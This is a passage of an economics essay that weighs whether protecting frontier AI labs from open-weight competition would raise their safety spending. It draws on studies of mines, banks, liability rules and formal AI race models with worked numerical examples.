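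McManus and Schaur explain this with a model in which a plant that may soon close pushes its workers harder because it has less reason to worry about what today's injuries will cost it later, not because it lacks cash. Protection from competition might then improve safety by making a firm more likely to survive, even if the firm was never short of money. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023), however, report that Chinese imports worsened safety at American manufacturers partly by leaving firms fewer resources for it, and partly because workers who feared for their jobs followed safety rules less. The effect was weaker at firms with distinctive products and in concentrated markets, a description that fits frontier labs better than small furniture makers.

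*Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (Lai, Lu and Ng, 2022) found the opposite for whole industries. Those facing more import competition had lower injury rates and a larger share of safe jobs. Both findings could be true, because if imports eliminate the most dangerous jobs, an industry's average injury rate can fall even while the remaining plants become less careful. McManus and Schaur's study is more relevant to how an existing lab would change its behaviour, because it followed individual plants over time.

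### When higher prices make safety more expensive

Protection from open-weight competition would bring a lab money by letting it charge more or by sending it customers who had been using open models. Either would make its products more profitable to supply, so any safety work that interfered with supplying them would cost the lab more in lost profit. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism on American metal mines in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, using quarterly records from 1983 onward and the world prices of 16 commodities. When the price of copper rises, a copper mine has more money for new equipment, but each hour its miners spend on training or maintenance costs the company more in lost revenue.

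The lost output mattered more. When the price of a mine's own metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, and inspectors on routine visits found 0.13% more safety violations. The increase in injuries wasn't limited to newly hired miners, and it included severe injuries, which are hard to hide.

Charles and colleagues then measured the effect of cash separately from the effect of a mine's own prices. If a gold mine's owner also has a silver mine, the gold mine can receive money when silver rises, even if the price of gold hasn't changed. A 1% rise in the prices of the metals produced by the owner's other mines lowered a mine's injury rate by about 0.02%. Extra cash did make mines safer, as the argument for protecting labs requires, when it came from the owner's other mines rather than from a higher price for the mine's own metal.

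Injury rates also rose more with the price of what a mine produced if the mine belonged to a larger group, and so could draw on other mines' earnings. A 1% price increase raised the injury rate by 0.16% at these mines, compared with 0.07% at mines on their own. A likely reason is that the mines on their own were short of cash and used some of the gain to fix problems they had been unable to afford to fix before, while the mines in groups had fewer such problems.

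A frontier lab faces the same tradeoff with computing power that a mine faces with its miners' hours. A chip running safety tests cannot serve paying customers, and labs are already short of chips. If a ban on open models brought labs more customers, they would lose more sales with each test they ran and each week they held back a finished model. A well-funded lab resembles the mines in groups, where this effect was stronger.

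The comparison is loose in some respects. Digging faster is physically dangerous, unlike serving more customers, and much safety research depends more on people than on chips. Mines also have a reason to hurry while metal prices are temporarily high, which a lab with lasting protection from competition would not have. But Charles and colleagues cite Hummels and others (2016), who found more injuries after a permanent rise in export demand, so haste during temporary booms is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

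### Whether cash limits safety work at frontier labs

The effects of money on safety are clearest at small airlines, small polluters and companies with heavy debts. But Anthropic already has the cash to pay for more safety work, and could hire another hundred safety researchers now if it could find them. Good researchers, computing power and time before a rival's next release are all harder to get than cash, and extra profit buys them slowly or not at all. The argument that more cash would lead to more safety spending applies somewhat better to OpenAI, which has less to spare.

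Labs feel short of money. Anthropic has committed to spend far more on future computing than it has in hand, and a safety team that wants more chips has to compete with everyone else who wants them. Teams would compete for extra profit in the same way, so there is little reason to expect safety to get a larger share of the new money than of the old unless protection from open-weight competition changed the lab's priorities.

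The economist Michael Jensen's 1986 theory of free cash flow is a reason to expect labs to spend extra profits on growth rather than safety. Free cash flow is the cash a firm has left after funding every project that is worth its cost. Jensen argued that shareholders would like to have this cash, but managers tend to keep it and use it to make the firm bigger. His main example was the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s, when companies kept spending heavily on exploration that earned poor returns. At a frontier lab, the natural equivalent is a larger training run. The theory fits the labs imperfectly, because their investors also want rapid growth and would approve of spending the money on computing power.

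When shareholders want cash, they can get most of a company's extra money. In *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes studied the 2004 US tax holiday on foreign profits that companies brought home. Its supporters had said it would help companies that were short of money to invest. Each dollar brought home was associated with an extra 60 to 92 cents in payments to shareholders. Domestic investment, employment and research did not increase, even at companies that seemed short of money or had lobbied for the holiday.

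After the same event, Cohn and Wardlaw found fewer injuries and Xu and Kim found less pollution. The findings are compatible if safety improvements were cheap compared with the $312 billion that companies brought home. A few cents of each dollar, too little to show up in the investment figures, could have paid for new guards on machines and better waste treatment. This gives some support to the case for protecting labs, since their safety spending could rise even if they put only a small share of their extra profits into it.

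They can also reply that a lab's money comes from investors, who pay for expected profit. Suppose a shield were worth $1.7 billion a quarter to Anthropic, or $6.8 billion a year, using the earlier generous guess for its gain on easy tasks. If investors expected that gain to last and valued it at 15 times the yearly amount, the company would be worth about $100 billion more and could sell shares at the higher valuation. A shield could therefore let a lab raise far more money than its yearly profits suggest.

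The reply is correct about how labs get their money. It does less to show that a lack of money limits safety spending, because investors have supplied enormous amounts without any protection from open-weight competition. Money would matter much more if investors stopped. A lab with tens of billions of dollars due within a year and no new funding would be in the position of the companies whose debts fell due in 2008, where Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that injuries rose by nearly 3%. The cash argument is most convincing here, because protection would support expected profits and so make such a crisis less likely. Even so, labs might respond to better prospects by committing to still more data centres, which would leave them just as exposed as before.

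### How much of each extra dollar would have to reach safety

If higher prices make safety work more expensive, a shield has two opposite effects on a lab's safety spending:

change in safety spending = (share of extra profit spent on safety × extra profit) − safety work dropped because it now costs more in lost sales

If the lab spent one cent of each extra dollar on safety, the extra $1.7 billion a quarter would add $17 million to its quarterly safety spending. If it also moved $50 million worth of computing power a quarter from safety tests to its new customers, it would have to spend about three cents of each extra dollar on safety to keep the total from falling. If it moved nothing away from safety, any share above zero would raise the total.

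More safety spending would not necessarily make the lab's models less dangerous, because the lab may spend the rest of its extra profit on making them more powerful. If it spent all the rest that way, and one dollar of safety work offset the danger added by nine dollars of capabilities work, the lab would have to put ten cents of each extra dollar into safety to keep the danger from growing. If a dollar of safety work offset only four dollars of capabilities work, the lab would have to put in twenty cents. Nobody knows the true ratio, and it surely differs between, say, blocking help with cyberattacks and preventing loss of control.

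None of these studies measures the share of extra profit that companies spend on safety. They count accidents, injuries and chemical releases, and Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies generally don't track their safety spending. The research on the tax holiday gives at most a rough ceiling for the companies it covers. If shareholders received 60 to 92 cents of each dollar, 8 to 40 cents were left for debts, safety and everything else. That ceiling is a poor guide to labs, which have far more use for the money themselves. To estimate the share for a lab, researchers would need its safety budget before and after a change in profit unrelated to safety. They would have to count computing power and delays as well as salaries.

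## Whether a firm with more to lose takes more care

Protection from open-weight competition could make a lab more careful even if it gave the lab no spare cash. A lab with a larger franchise value (often called charter value in writing on banking) has more future profit to lose, and so a stronger reason to avoid a disaster. McManus and Schaur applied the same reasoning to threatened factories.

### How much safety spending a firm's value supports

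Suppose a lab has a franchise value of V and, if it spends nothing on safety, a chance h of causing a disaster that ruins it. Spending s on safety lowers that chance to h·e^(−ks), where k measures how fast the spending works. The lab chooses s to maximise the value it can expect to keep, minus the cost of the safety work:

(1 − h·e^(−ks))·V − s

The lab gains by spending more until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens when k·h·e^(−ks)·V = 1, and solving for s gives:

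s* = (1/k)·ln(k·h·V)

With invented values of 10% for h and 0.01 per $1 million for k, every $69 million spent halves the remaining risk.

| Value at stake | Safety spending | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0 | 10% |
| $10 billion | $230 million | 1% |
| $20 billion | $300 million | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | $690 million | 0.01% |

If protection from open-weight competition doubled the lab's value from $10 billion to $20 billion, the lab would spend about $70 million more on safety, which would halve the remaining risk. Each later doubling would add the same $70 million, because each dollar spent on safety removes less risk than the one before it.

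The last row also shows how much spending a $1 trillion loss to society would justify. A lab worth $10 billion that could cause such a loss would spend only a third of that amount, and the disaster would be a hundred times as likely as if the lab had spent the full amount.

### Why economists looked at banks

A bank's owners keep the profit when risky loans pay off, but depositors, or the government that insures them, bear much of the loss when the bank fails. A lab that releases a risky model early is in a similar position, since it gets the sales and outsiders suffer much of any harm.

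Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why American deposit insurance had worked well for most of its fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Banks paid a fixed rate for the insurance however much risk they took, so they had always had a reason to gamble. Keeley hypothesized that limits on competition had made bank charters too valuable to risk. As competition increased, charters lost value, and banks bought riskier assets and held less capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first). Keeley's 1988 working paper tested this hypothesis on 85 large companies that owned banks, using data from 1970 to 1986.

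*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) reports that Keeley found a direct link between the reforms, lower franchise values and more bank failures. But the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from competition.

Hellmann and colleagues worked out when a bank would choose to gamble. In their model, a bank stays careful as long as:

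extra profit from gambling now ≤ chance that the gamble fails × present value of the future profits it would lose

Suppose a careful bank earns $10 million a year, and its owners value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Its future profits are then worth $90 million. A gamble with a one-in-ten chance of ruin costs the owners $9 million on average, so they would turn it down if it added only $6 million to this year's expected profit. If competition halved the bank's yearly profit, its future profits would be worth $45 million and the same gamble would cost the owners only $4.5 million on average, so they would take it.

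The model also covers keeping new banks out, a policy much like a shield. Hellmann and colleagues found that this raises franchise value, but that existing banks can still take each other's depositors by offering higher interest. A shield would have the same limitation, because the labs could still take each other's customers. For banks, Hellmann and colleagues preferred to combine capital rules with a ceiling on the interest banks could pay.

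Even ceilings on deposit interest didn't fully protect banks' franchise value. In the 1960s and 1970s, American banks that couldn't compete on interest spent part of their protected profit competing with free toasters, new branches and advertising. Labs protected from open-weight competition could likewise spend part of their profit outbidding each other for chips and researchers.

### The argument that competition makes banks safer

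Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the existing evidence "mixed" and argued that the theory had missed an effect in the opposite direction. A bank with few rivals charges more interest on its loans. Borrowers who owe more interest need a bigger success to come out ahead, so they choose riskier projects, which makes the bank's loans riskier. In this model, more competition lowers interest rates and makes banks safer.

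Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2008), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, accepted that effect but pointed out that high interest also protects a bank, because the interest from borrowers who repay covers the losses on those who don't. Boyd and de Nicoló had assumed that all loans succeed or fail together, in which case this protection never helps. If some borrowers can repay while others fail, the two effects work in opposite directions.

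The table below applies Martinez-Miera and Repullo's formulas to four interest rates, using the values from their main example. The bank loses 45% of each failed loan. More competition lowers the interest rate.

| Interest rate on loans | Average share of loans that fail | Share of failures the bank can survive | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 53% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 11% | 31% | 4.1% |
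| 4% | 3% | 8% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 21% |

In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, a bank's risk of failure first falls and then rises as competition increases, forming a U-shape. In the main example, the risk is lowest with three banks. If borrowers react twice as strongly to interest rates, the lowest point moves to about ten banks, and if they don't react at all, a single bank is safest. Martinez-Miera and Repullo chose these values to illustrate the shape, so the example doesn't show how many banks, or labs, a real market should have. When they added franchise value to the model, the U-shape remained, and banks were safer at every level of competition except the lowest point, where the risk stayed the same.

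They also considered borrowers who can raise money in a bond market instead of from a bank. The bond market limits what banks can charge, much as an open-weight model limits a lab's price. If that limit is very low, the loss of the cushion matters most, so closing the bond market would make banks safer. If the limit is high, closing it could make them riskier.

Neither effect applies well to AI. A customer who pays more for a coding model has no obvious reason to use it more dangerously, so Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism gives little reason to think that protection would make labs riskier. The cushion of a higher profit margin could help a lab survive a lawsuit, but it wouldn't prevent the harm that led to it. The incentive to protect future profits could still apply, so for AI it matters more whether banks changed their behaviour when competition changed than where the U reaches its lowest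 point.

### What banks did when competition changed

Some of the best evidence comes from a banking rule in nineteenth-century America. Anyone opening a national bank needed at least $50,000 of capital if the town had up to 6,000 people in the latest census, and the minimum doubled above 6,000. Banks that were already open did not have to add capital, so when a census put their town just over the line, they gained some protection from newcomers.

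*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) compares existing banks in towns just above and just below the line after the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890. Over the next decade, towns above the line gained on average 0.21 to 0.27 fewer new national banks than towns below it, a large difference since most towns had only one or two. Existing banks in the towns above the line were also 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to fail. The average failure rate in the whole sample was only 4%, so banks just below the line must have failed unusually often, and the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

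The protected banks also expanded their lending more slowly, by 12 to 15 percentage points over the decade, even in towns where no new bank opened. This suggests that the threat of a new rival was enough to make banks lend faster. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on “The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability”*, reran the study and reproduced the failure result exactly, but the lending result lost statistical significance when they dropped the most extreme 1% of observations at each end.

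These banks had no deposit insurance, no central bank and no prospect of a government rescue. According to the study's 2019 draft, shareholders of a failed bank could lose their investment and then as much again from their own property. Competition seems to have made banks riskier even though their owners had a lot to lose.

Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, reached the same conclusion for a period when the government did insure deposits. For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states, but they opened to one another at different times between 1982 and 1995. When California admitted banks from Arizona, for example, banks in southern California faced more new competition than those in the north because they were closer to Arizona. The researchers used these distances to estimate how much competition each banking company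 faced, so they could compare companies in the same state and year.

Their 2017 working paper covers 446 companies that owned banks from 1987 to 1995. Moving a company from low competition (25th percentile) to high (75th) raised the volatility of its share price by about 50%, and its losses on its worst trading days by a similar amount. Profits and franchise values fell too, as Keeley's explanation predicts. But the banks also moved into riskier lines of business and lent more to customers they didn't know, so lost franchise value may explain only part of the increase in risk. A volatile share price is also much less serious than a bank failure.

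Other evidence conflicts with this. Jayaratne and Strahan found in 1998 that bad loans became less common after states opened their banking markets. Jiang and colleagues object that whatever led a state to open up may also have changed how risky its banks were. They also cite a comparison showing that countries with higher barriers to new banks were more likely to have banking crises, but raise a similar objection to it. In a study of the 1930s, summarised in the 2019 draft, Carlson and Mitchener found that banks facing a large and diversified newcomer either became more efficient or left the market.

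The studies of the 6,000-person line and of distances between banks best separate the effects of competition from those of the changes that usually accompany it, and both find that competition made individual banks riskier. That is fairly good evidence for the franchise-value argument in banking. But protection may also make firms less honest. Jiang and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which competition reduced how much banks manipulated their accounts. Similarly, a protected lab might take more care with its models but be less open about its incidents, which would matter because outsiders learn about many of them only from the lab.

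### Harms larger than the lab is worth

In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when a firm can cause more harm than it can pay for. A firm can lose no more than it is worth, so harm beyond that amount doesn't make it more careful. In the earlier example, a lab worth $10 billion spends $230 million on safety whether its disaster would cost society $10 billion or $1 trillion. The larger loss would justify spending $690 million, which is $460 million more. Protection that doubled the lab's value would raise its spending by only about $70 million.

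How far a firm's incentive to take care falls short depends partly on the law. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so its incentive is too weak if the potential harm exceeds its assets. Under a negligence rule, a firm that meets the required standard of care pays nothing. Shavell showed that this can lead a firm to meet the standard even if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause.

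Suppose a court required $690 million of safety spending, and a lab's only potential loss was the court's judgment. A lab worth about $370 billion would be indifferent between complying and spending $590 million while facing another $100 million in expected losses. A more valuable lab would comply. Protection from open-weight competition could therefore lead a lab worth slightly less than $370 billion to spend about $100 million more on safety, by raising its value above that threshold. This would require courts to be able to define adequate care for a technology that changes every few months.

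### Harms that would not cost the lab its business

The formula assumes that a disaster always ruins the lab that caused it, but investigators may not be able to trace the harm to that lab. Someone planning an attack with AI might consult several companies' models, use an open-weight model for the worst parts and delete the records. If investigators had a one-in-ten chance of tracing the harm to a lab, that lab would act as if it had a tenth as much to lose. In the example, a lab worth $10 billion would spend nothing on safety, and a lab worth $1 trillion would spend $460 million instead of $690 million. A ban on business use of open models would not make tracing easier.

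The lab might also survive a disaster that investigators traced to it. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, a regulator closes every bank that cannot repay its depositors. AI labs have no such regulator. Governments can act harshly, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June, but a government that relied on a lab for defence, or feared the economic damage of closing it, might keep it running after a serious failure. If a lab expected to lose only a tenth of its value, its incentive to take care would be as weak as if it stood to lose everything but investigators had only a one-in-ten chance of tracing the harm.

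The worst catastrophes could destroy every lab's value, whichever lab caused them. If a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its rivals will cause such a catastrophe, its own care protects its business only in the other 80% of cases. With the same numbers, that risk lowers its safety spending by about $22 million.

The lab also ignores what its own failure would cost the others. Three labs worth $10 billion each would do best as a group if each spent about $340 million on safety, but each would choose to spend less than $230 million on its own. Raising every lab's value would raise all their spending but would not close this gap. In models of racing, the shared risk can also affect how fast each lab moves.

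### Labs worth more than a trillion dollars

Supporters of protection can reply that the leading labs are no longer small compared with the harm they might cause. Anthropic is now a public company worth over $1 trillion, and few companies have ever had so much to lose. If a disaster would cost society $1 trillion and would certainly ruin the lab, the lab has a self-interested reason to spend the full $690 million on safety. Anthropic's shares also trade every day, so a serious incident could cost investors and employees a lot of money within hours.

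This is a good argument that the largest labs have a selfish reason to be careful. It is a much weaker argument for a shield, because Anthropic reached that value while competing with open-weight models. The previous section generously estimated that a shield might add $100 billion to the company's value. Starting from $1 trillion, that would raise safety spending in the example by less than $10 million, or about 1.4%, and lower the remaining risk by 9%. If safety work were ten times as expensive, the lab would spend $4.6 billion and the shield would add $95 million, still only about 2%.

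Protection from open-weight competition would matter much more to a lab that these rivals could drive out of business. Doubling such a lab's value from $10 billion to $20 billion would raise its safety spending by 30%. This fits the evidence on profits and cash, where small airlines and heavily indebted companies responded most.

For franchise value to restrain a lab, the people who run it must also care about profits years from now. In *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, Corbae and Levine (2024) model banks whose managers can be more short-sighted than shareholders. They conclude that regulators can offset much of the risk from competition by making managers take a longer view and by limiting how much banks borrow. The leaders of an AI lab may care a great deal about the future and still give little weight to profits ten years away if they expect the next two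 or three years to decide which company leads.

Investors may also discourage long delays for testing. Much of a $1 trillion lab's value comes from profits it has not yet earned, and investors may think it will earn them only if it keeps up with its closest rivals. If so, its share price would fall after a long delay as well as after a disaster. Several months of extra testing would then put part of the lab's value at risk, so a higher value would no longer guarantee more safety spending.

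## How the number of labs and the size of the prize affect the race

A lab that holds back a model for testing loses more when its rivals are close and when a lot depends on staying ahead of them. Shielding labs from open-weight competition could change both. If it pushed some developers out of the race, the remaining labs would have fewer rivals and could go more slowly. But the first lab to reach a new capability would also earn more from it if no cheap open-weight version appeared a few months later, and that larger prize would give labs a reason to hurry. Several economic models of AI races cover one or both of these effects, and a race with fewer labs is not safer in all of them.

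### How teams trade safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early model of this kind and was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing, so a larger commercial prize would raise it.

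Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If μ and enmity (e) are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. The formula multiplies the number of teams by their enmity, so halving one and doubling the other leaves the risk unchanged. For example, the chance of disaster is 37.5% with either four teams at an enmity of 0.4 or two teams at 0.8. By this reasoning, protection that removed half the labs from the race would not lower the risk if it also doubled what the others stood to lose by coming second.

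Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can also make the race safer when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With μ at 1, the same change raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%.

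### Whether fewer racers are safer

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found a more general exception. In his model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe hits everyone if the least restricted version passes an unknown threshold. A single developer would be the most careful. Having two developers is the worst case, and each additional competitor makes all of them more careful, at least when winning is worth little compared with avoiding the catastrophe.

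When the prize is small, developers are less tempted to loosen restrictions if they have more competitors. A small increase in strength is then less likely to decide the winner, but the developer that causes the catastrophe still suffers all of its own loss. The temptation is roughly proportional to (N−1)/N², where N is the number of developers, which gives 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. Going from three labs to two would therefore make this race slightly more dangerous.

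In Polborn's model, the number of labs matters much less than how decisively a stronger technology wins. If even a small advantage is nearly certain to win, every developer drops all restrictions, however little the prize is worth. Protection from open-weight competition could therefore do more harm than any change in the number of labs if it made it easier for the leading lab to take the whole market.

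A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a model in which resources are scarce. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry uses more of them for speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

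The model also has a critical market size, above which a firm can expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI. The firms race anyway "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A firm that quits is still exposed to the catastrophe its rivals might cause.

Firms can keep racing even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose three firms race, each equally likely to win, with a 40% risk of catastrophe. The winner gets 60 if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100, whether or not it took part. Each firm expects 0.6 × 60 ÷ 3 − 40, or −28. If one firm quit and the risk fell to 35%, that firm would expect −35, so it stays in, although all three would prefer that nobody raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region", where firms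 invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting to lose by it. Raising the stakes for everyone does not by itself restrain them, although the paper finds that well-designed legal liability could.

Critical market size also matters for the argument that protected labs would have more money for safety. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is above the critical size, but may lower it when the number is below, because firms can then use some of the extra resources for safety. Dziuda therefore favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

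This is probably the best theoretical case for a shield, since a shield could do both. The case depends on whether today's frontier labs are already few enough, which is unclear, and on what happens to the resources of a developer that leaves. If a ban on Chinese models drove Moonshot out of the American market, OpenAI and Anthropic would get some of its customers but none of its chips. Chip controls fit the model better, because a processor that Nvidia can't sell in China can go to an American data centre.

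### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

A lab can also hurry by releasing a model before it has finished testing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice for two firms over two periods. Each firm can release its AI in the first period, which shows everyone whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters. Users may have built their work around the product by then, and their use helps the firm improve it.

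Suppose that a safe model earns 100 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 100 before it leaves the market, and the chance that a model is unsafe is 52%. The two labs' models are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and private testing always finds the truth. An untested release then loses 4 on average in the first period, shared between the labs if both release. If an early release lets a lab keep 60% of the market later, each lab's expected profit over both periods is:

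| | The lab releases early | The lab waits |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival releases early | 22 | 19.2 |
| Its rival waits | 24.8 | 24 |

Each lab earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn 22 each, although each would have earned 24 if both had waited.

If the first lab to release would keep only 55% of the market, each lab would do what it expected its rival to do, either wait or release early. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. At 53%, each lab does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. A difference of a few percentage points in market share can therefore determine whether both labs wait or both release early.

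Competition can also make labs wait too long to release their models. If private testing is poor and the two models are similar, each lab may prefer to let the other release first and learn from the result. This waiting lowers the labs' combined profit but may be good for everyone else. When a failure would severely harm society and the two periods matter about equally, Choi and colleagues find that the best outcome is for neither lab to release early.

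They suggest public support for open-weight AI as one way to prevent the race, because cheaper alternatives reduce the first mover's advantage. Shielding labs from open models would increase that advantage. The first lab to win customers could keep more of them if they had no open model to fall back on, and two labs that would have waited when the first mover's share was 53% might race when it was 60%. It is unclear how much open models weaken this advantage, since Anthropic's coding customers have been slow to switch even with open models available.

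Choi and colleagues leave out loss of control and the choice of how much to invest in safety, both of which matter a great deal for AI safety. In their model, firms can withdraw an unsafe product without further harm, which would not be possible if people had lost control of it. The firms choose only when to release, so the model applies to how long a lab delays release and not to its safety budget.

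### When a racing lab accepts another month of delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) combines the number of labs and the size of the prize in a single condition. The labs in his analysis divide their computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. He follows them from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger rises as models become more capable and falls as the labs learn more about safety. A lab that puts less computing power into capability research takes longer to reach the end of this period, which gives it more time to learn.

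Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Here V is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H, not the franchise value it stood for earlier. A V of 5% means that the month lowers H by 0.05.

Four other quantities decide whether a lab accepts the month:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the share of its value a lab loses by getting its profits a month later.
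- π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If every lab that survives has a value of B and the winner gets an extra prize of Π, then π = Π/(Π + N·B).
- κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ.

Suppose N labs are level and one considers slowing down by a month. Its work accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the hazard by only V/N, but it loses r because its profits arrive later.

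The lab also becomes less likely to win the prize. Its chance of winning was 1/N, and under Gan's contest formula a small delay lowers that chance by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) per month. Multiplying this drop by Π gives the expected loss per month. Dividing that loss by the lab's expected value, Π/N + B, gives the share of its value the lab loses per month, κ(N−1)π/N.

The lab accepts the month if the hazard it avoids is at least as large as the two losses together:

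V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition for a racing lab:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

If the labs decided together, they would count all of the hazard and could ignore the contest, since one of them would win the prize whatever the date. They would accept the month whenever V ≥ r.

In Gan's main example there are three labs, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if the delay lowers the hazard by at least 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If the three labs decided together, they would accept a month of delay that lowered the hazard by only 0.25%. Each racing lab would therefore refuse a month of extra testing that lowered the hazard by 5%, although all three would be better off if they all accepted it.

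Raising the value of everything at stake by the same proportion does not change a lab's decision here. If Π and B both double, π stays the same. In the earlier franchise-value formula, a more valuable lab spent more on safety because a dollar of safety work cost the same whatever the lab was worth. Here safety requires delay, and a more valuable lab loses more by delaying, so its greater value gives it no extra reason to slow down.

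### Adding a lab or enlarging the prize

The table shows how Gan's results change with the number of labs or the size of the prize. In the first three rows, Π stays at three times B, so π falls as labs join. The required hazard reductions for the last two rows follow from his condition.

| Case | Prize share (π) | Hazard reduction a lab requires per month of delay | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
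|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 0.60 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 0.43 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, smaller prize | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, larger prize | 0.75 | 12.0% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Removing one of three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and raising π from 0.5 to 0.75 increases it by 6, but these effects come from changes of different sizes. With three labs and B held constant, raising π from 0.5 to 0.75 means tripling the prize, and lowering it to 0.25 means cutting the prize to a third. No shield under discussion seems likely to triple the prize.

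The condition also shows how large a prize would cancel the benefit of having one fewer competitor. If a shield reduced four labs to three, the prize would have to nearly double before the three raced as hard as the four had. If it reduced three labs to two, no prize would be large enough. Even with π at 1, so that a lab that lost the race was worth nothing, each of the two would accept a month of delay for an 8.0% reduction in hazard, slightly less than each of the three required. On these numbers, a shield that actually removed a lab would slow the race.

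That result depends on how Gan counts hazard. In the main version, the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so each lab in a smaller industry is responsible for more of it and has more reason to be careful. Gan also tries a version in which every lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. There, going from three labs to two lowers the required reduction only from 8.3% to 7.5%, and a prize one third larger would cancel the slowdown. The shield would still lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 60%, because there would be two sources of danger instead of three, but neither remaining lab would be more careful.

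All of these percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. The three-lab row is therefore an assumption, and the other rows show how the model's results differ from it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a racing lab requires a reduction of only 1.7% for each month of delay. The prize then accounts for a little over half of that figure, compared with nine tenths in the main example, so changing its size would matter less.

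The 95% results are also hard to believe for a real business. They leave no computing power for customers, because the labs' payoffs in Gan's model don't include customer revenue during the period. A real lab needs that revenue, and protection from open-weight competition would make serving customers more profitable. Labs might then move chips to customers from capability research as well as from safety tests.

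The table's main limitation here is that Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power in every row, so it shows how much delay the labs accept but not how much else they would spend on safety. When he makes three racing labs put 25% into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, even though the labs respond by racing faster. Removing a lab has about as large an effect. Protection from open-weight competition would matter more if it led labs to do five times as much safety research than if it tripled the prize, but the evidence on how firms use extra profits gives little reason to expect such an increase.

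### How much a shield would enlarge the prize

A shield might add two kinds of profit, which have opposite effects under Gan's condition. Profit that goes only to the lab that gets ahead raises Π and speeds up the race. Profit that goes to every surviving lab, whichever one is ahead, raises B and slows the race, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what each lab hopes to keep.

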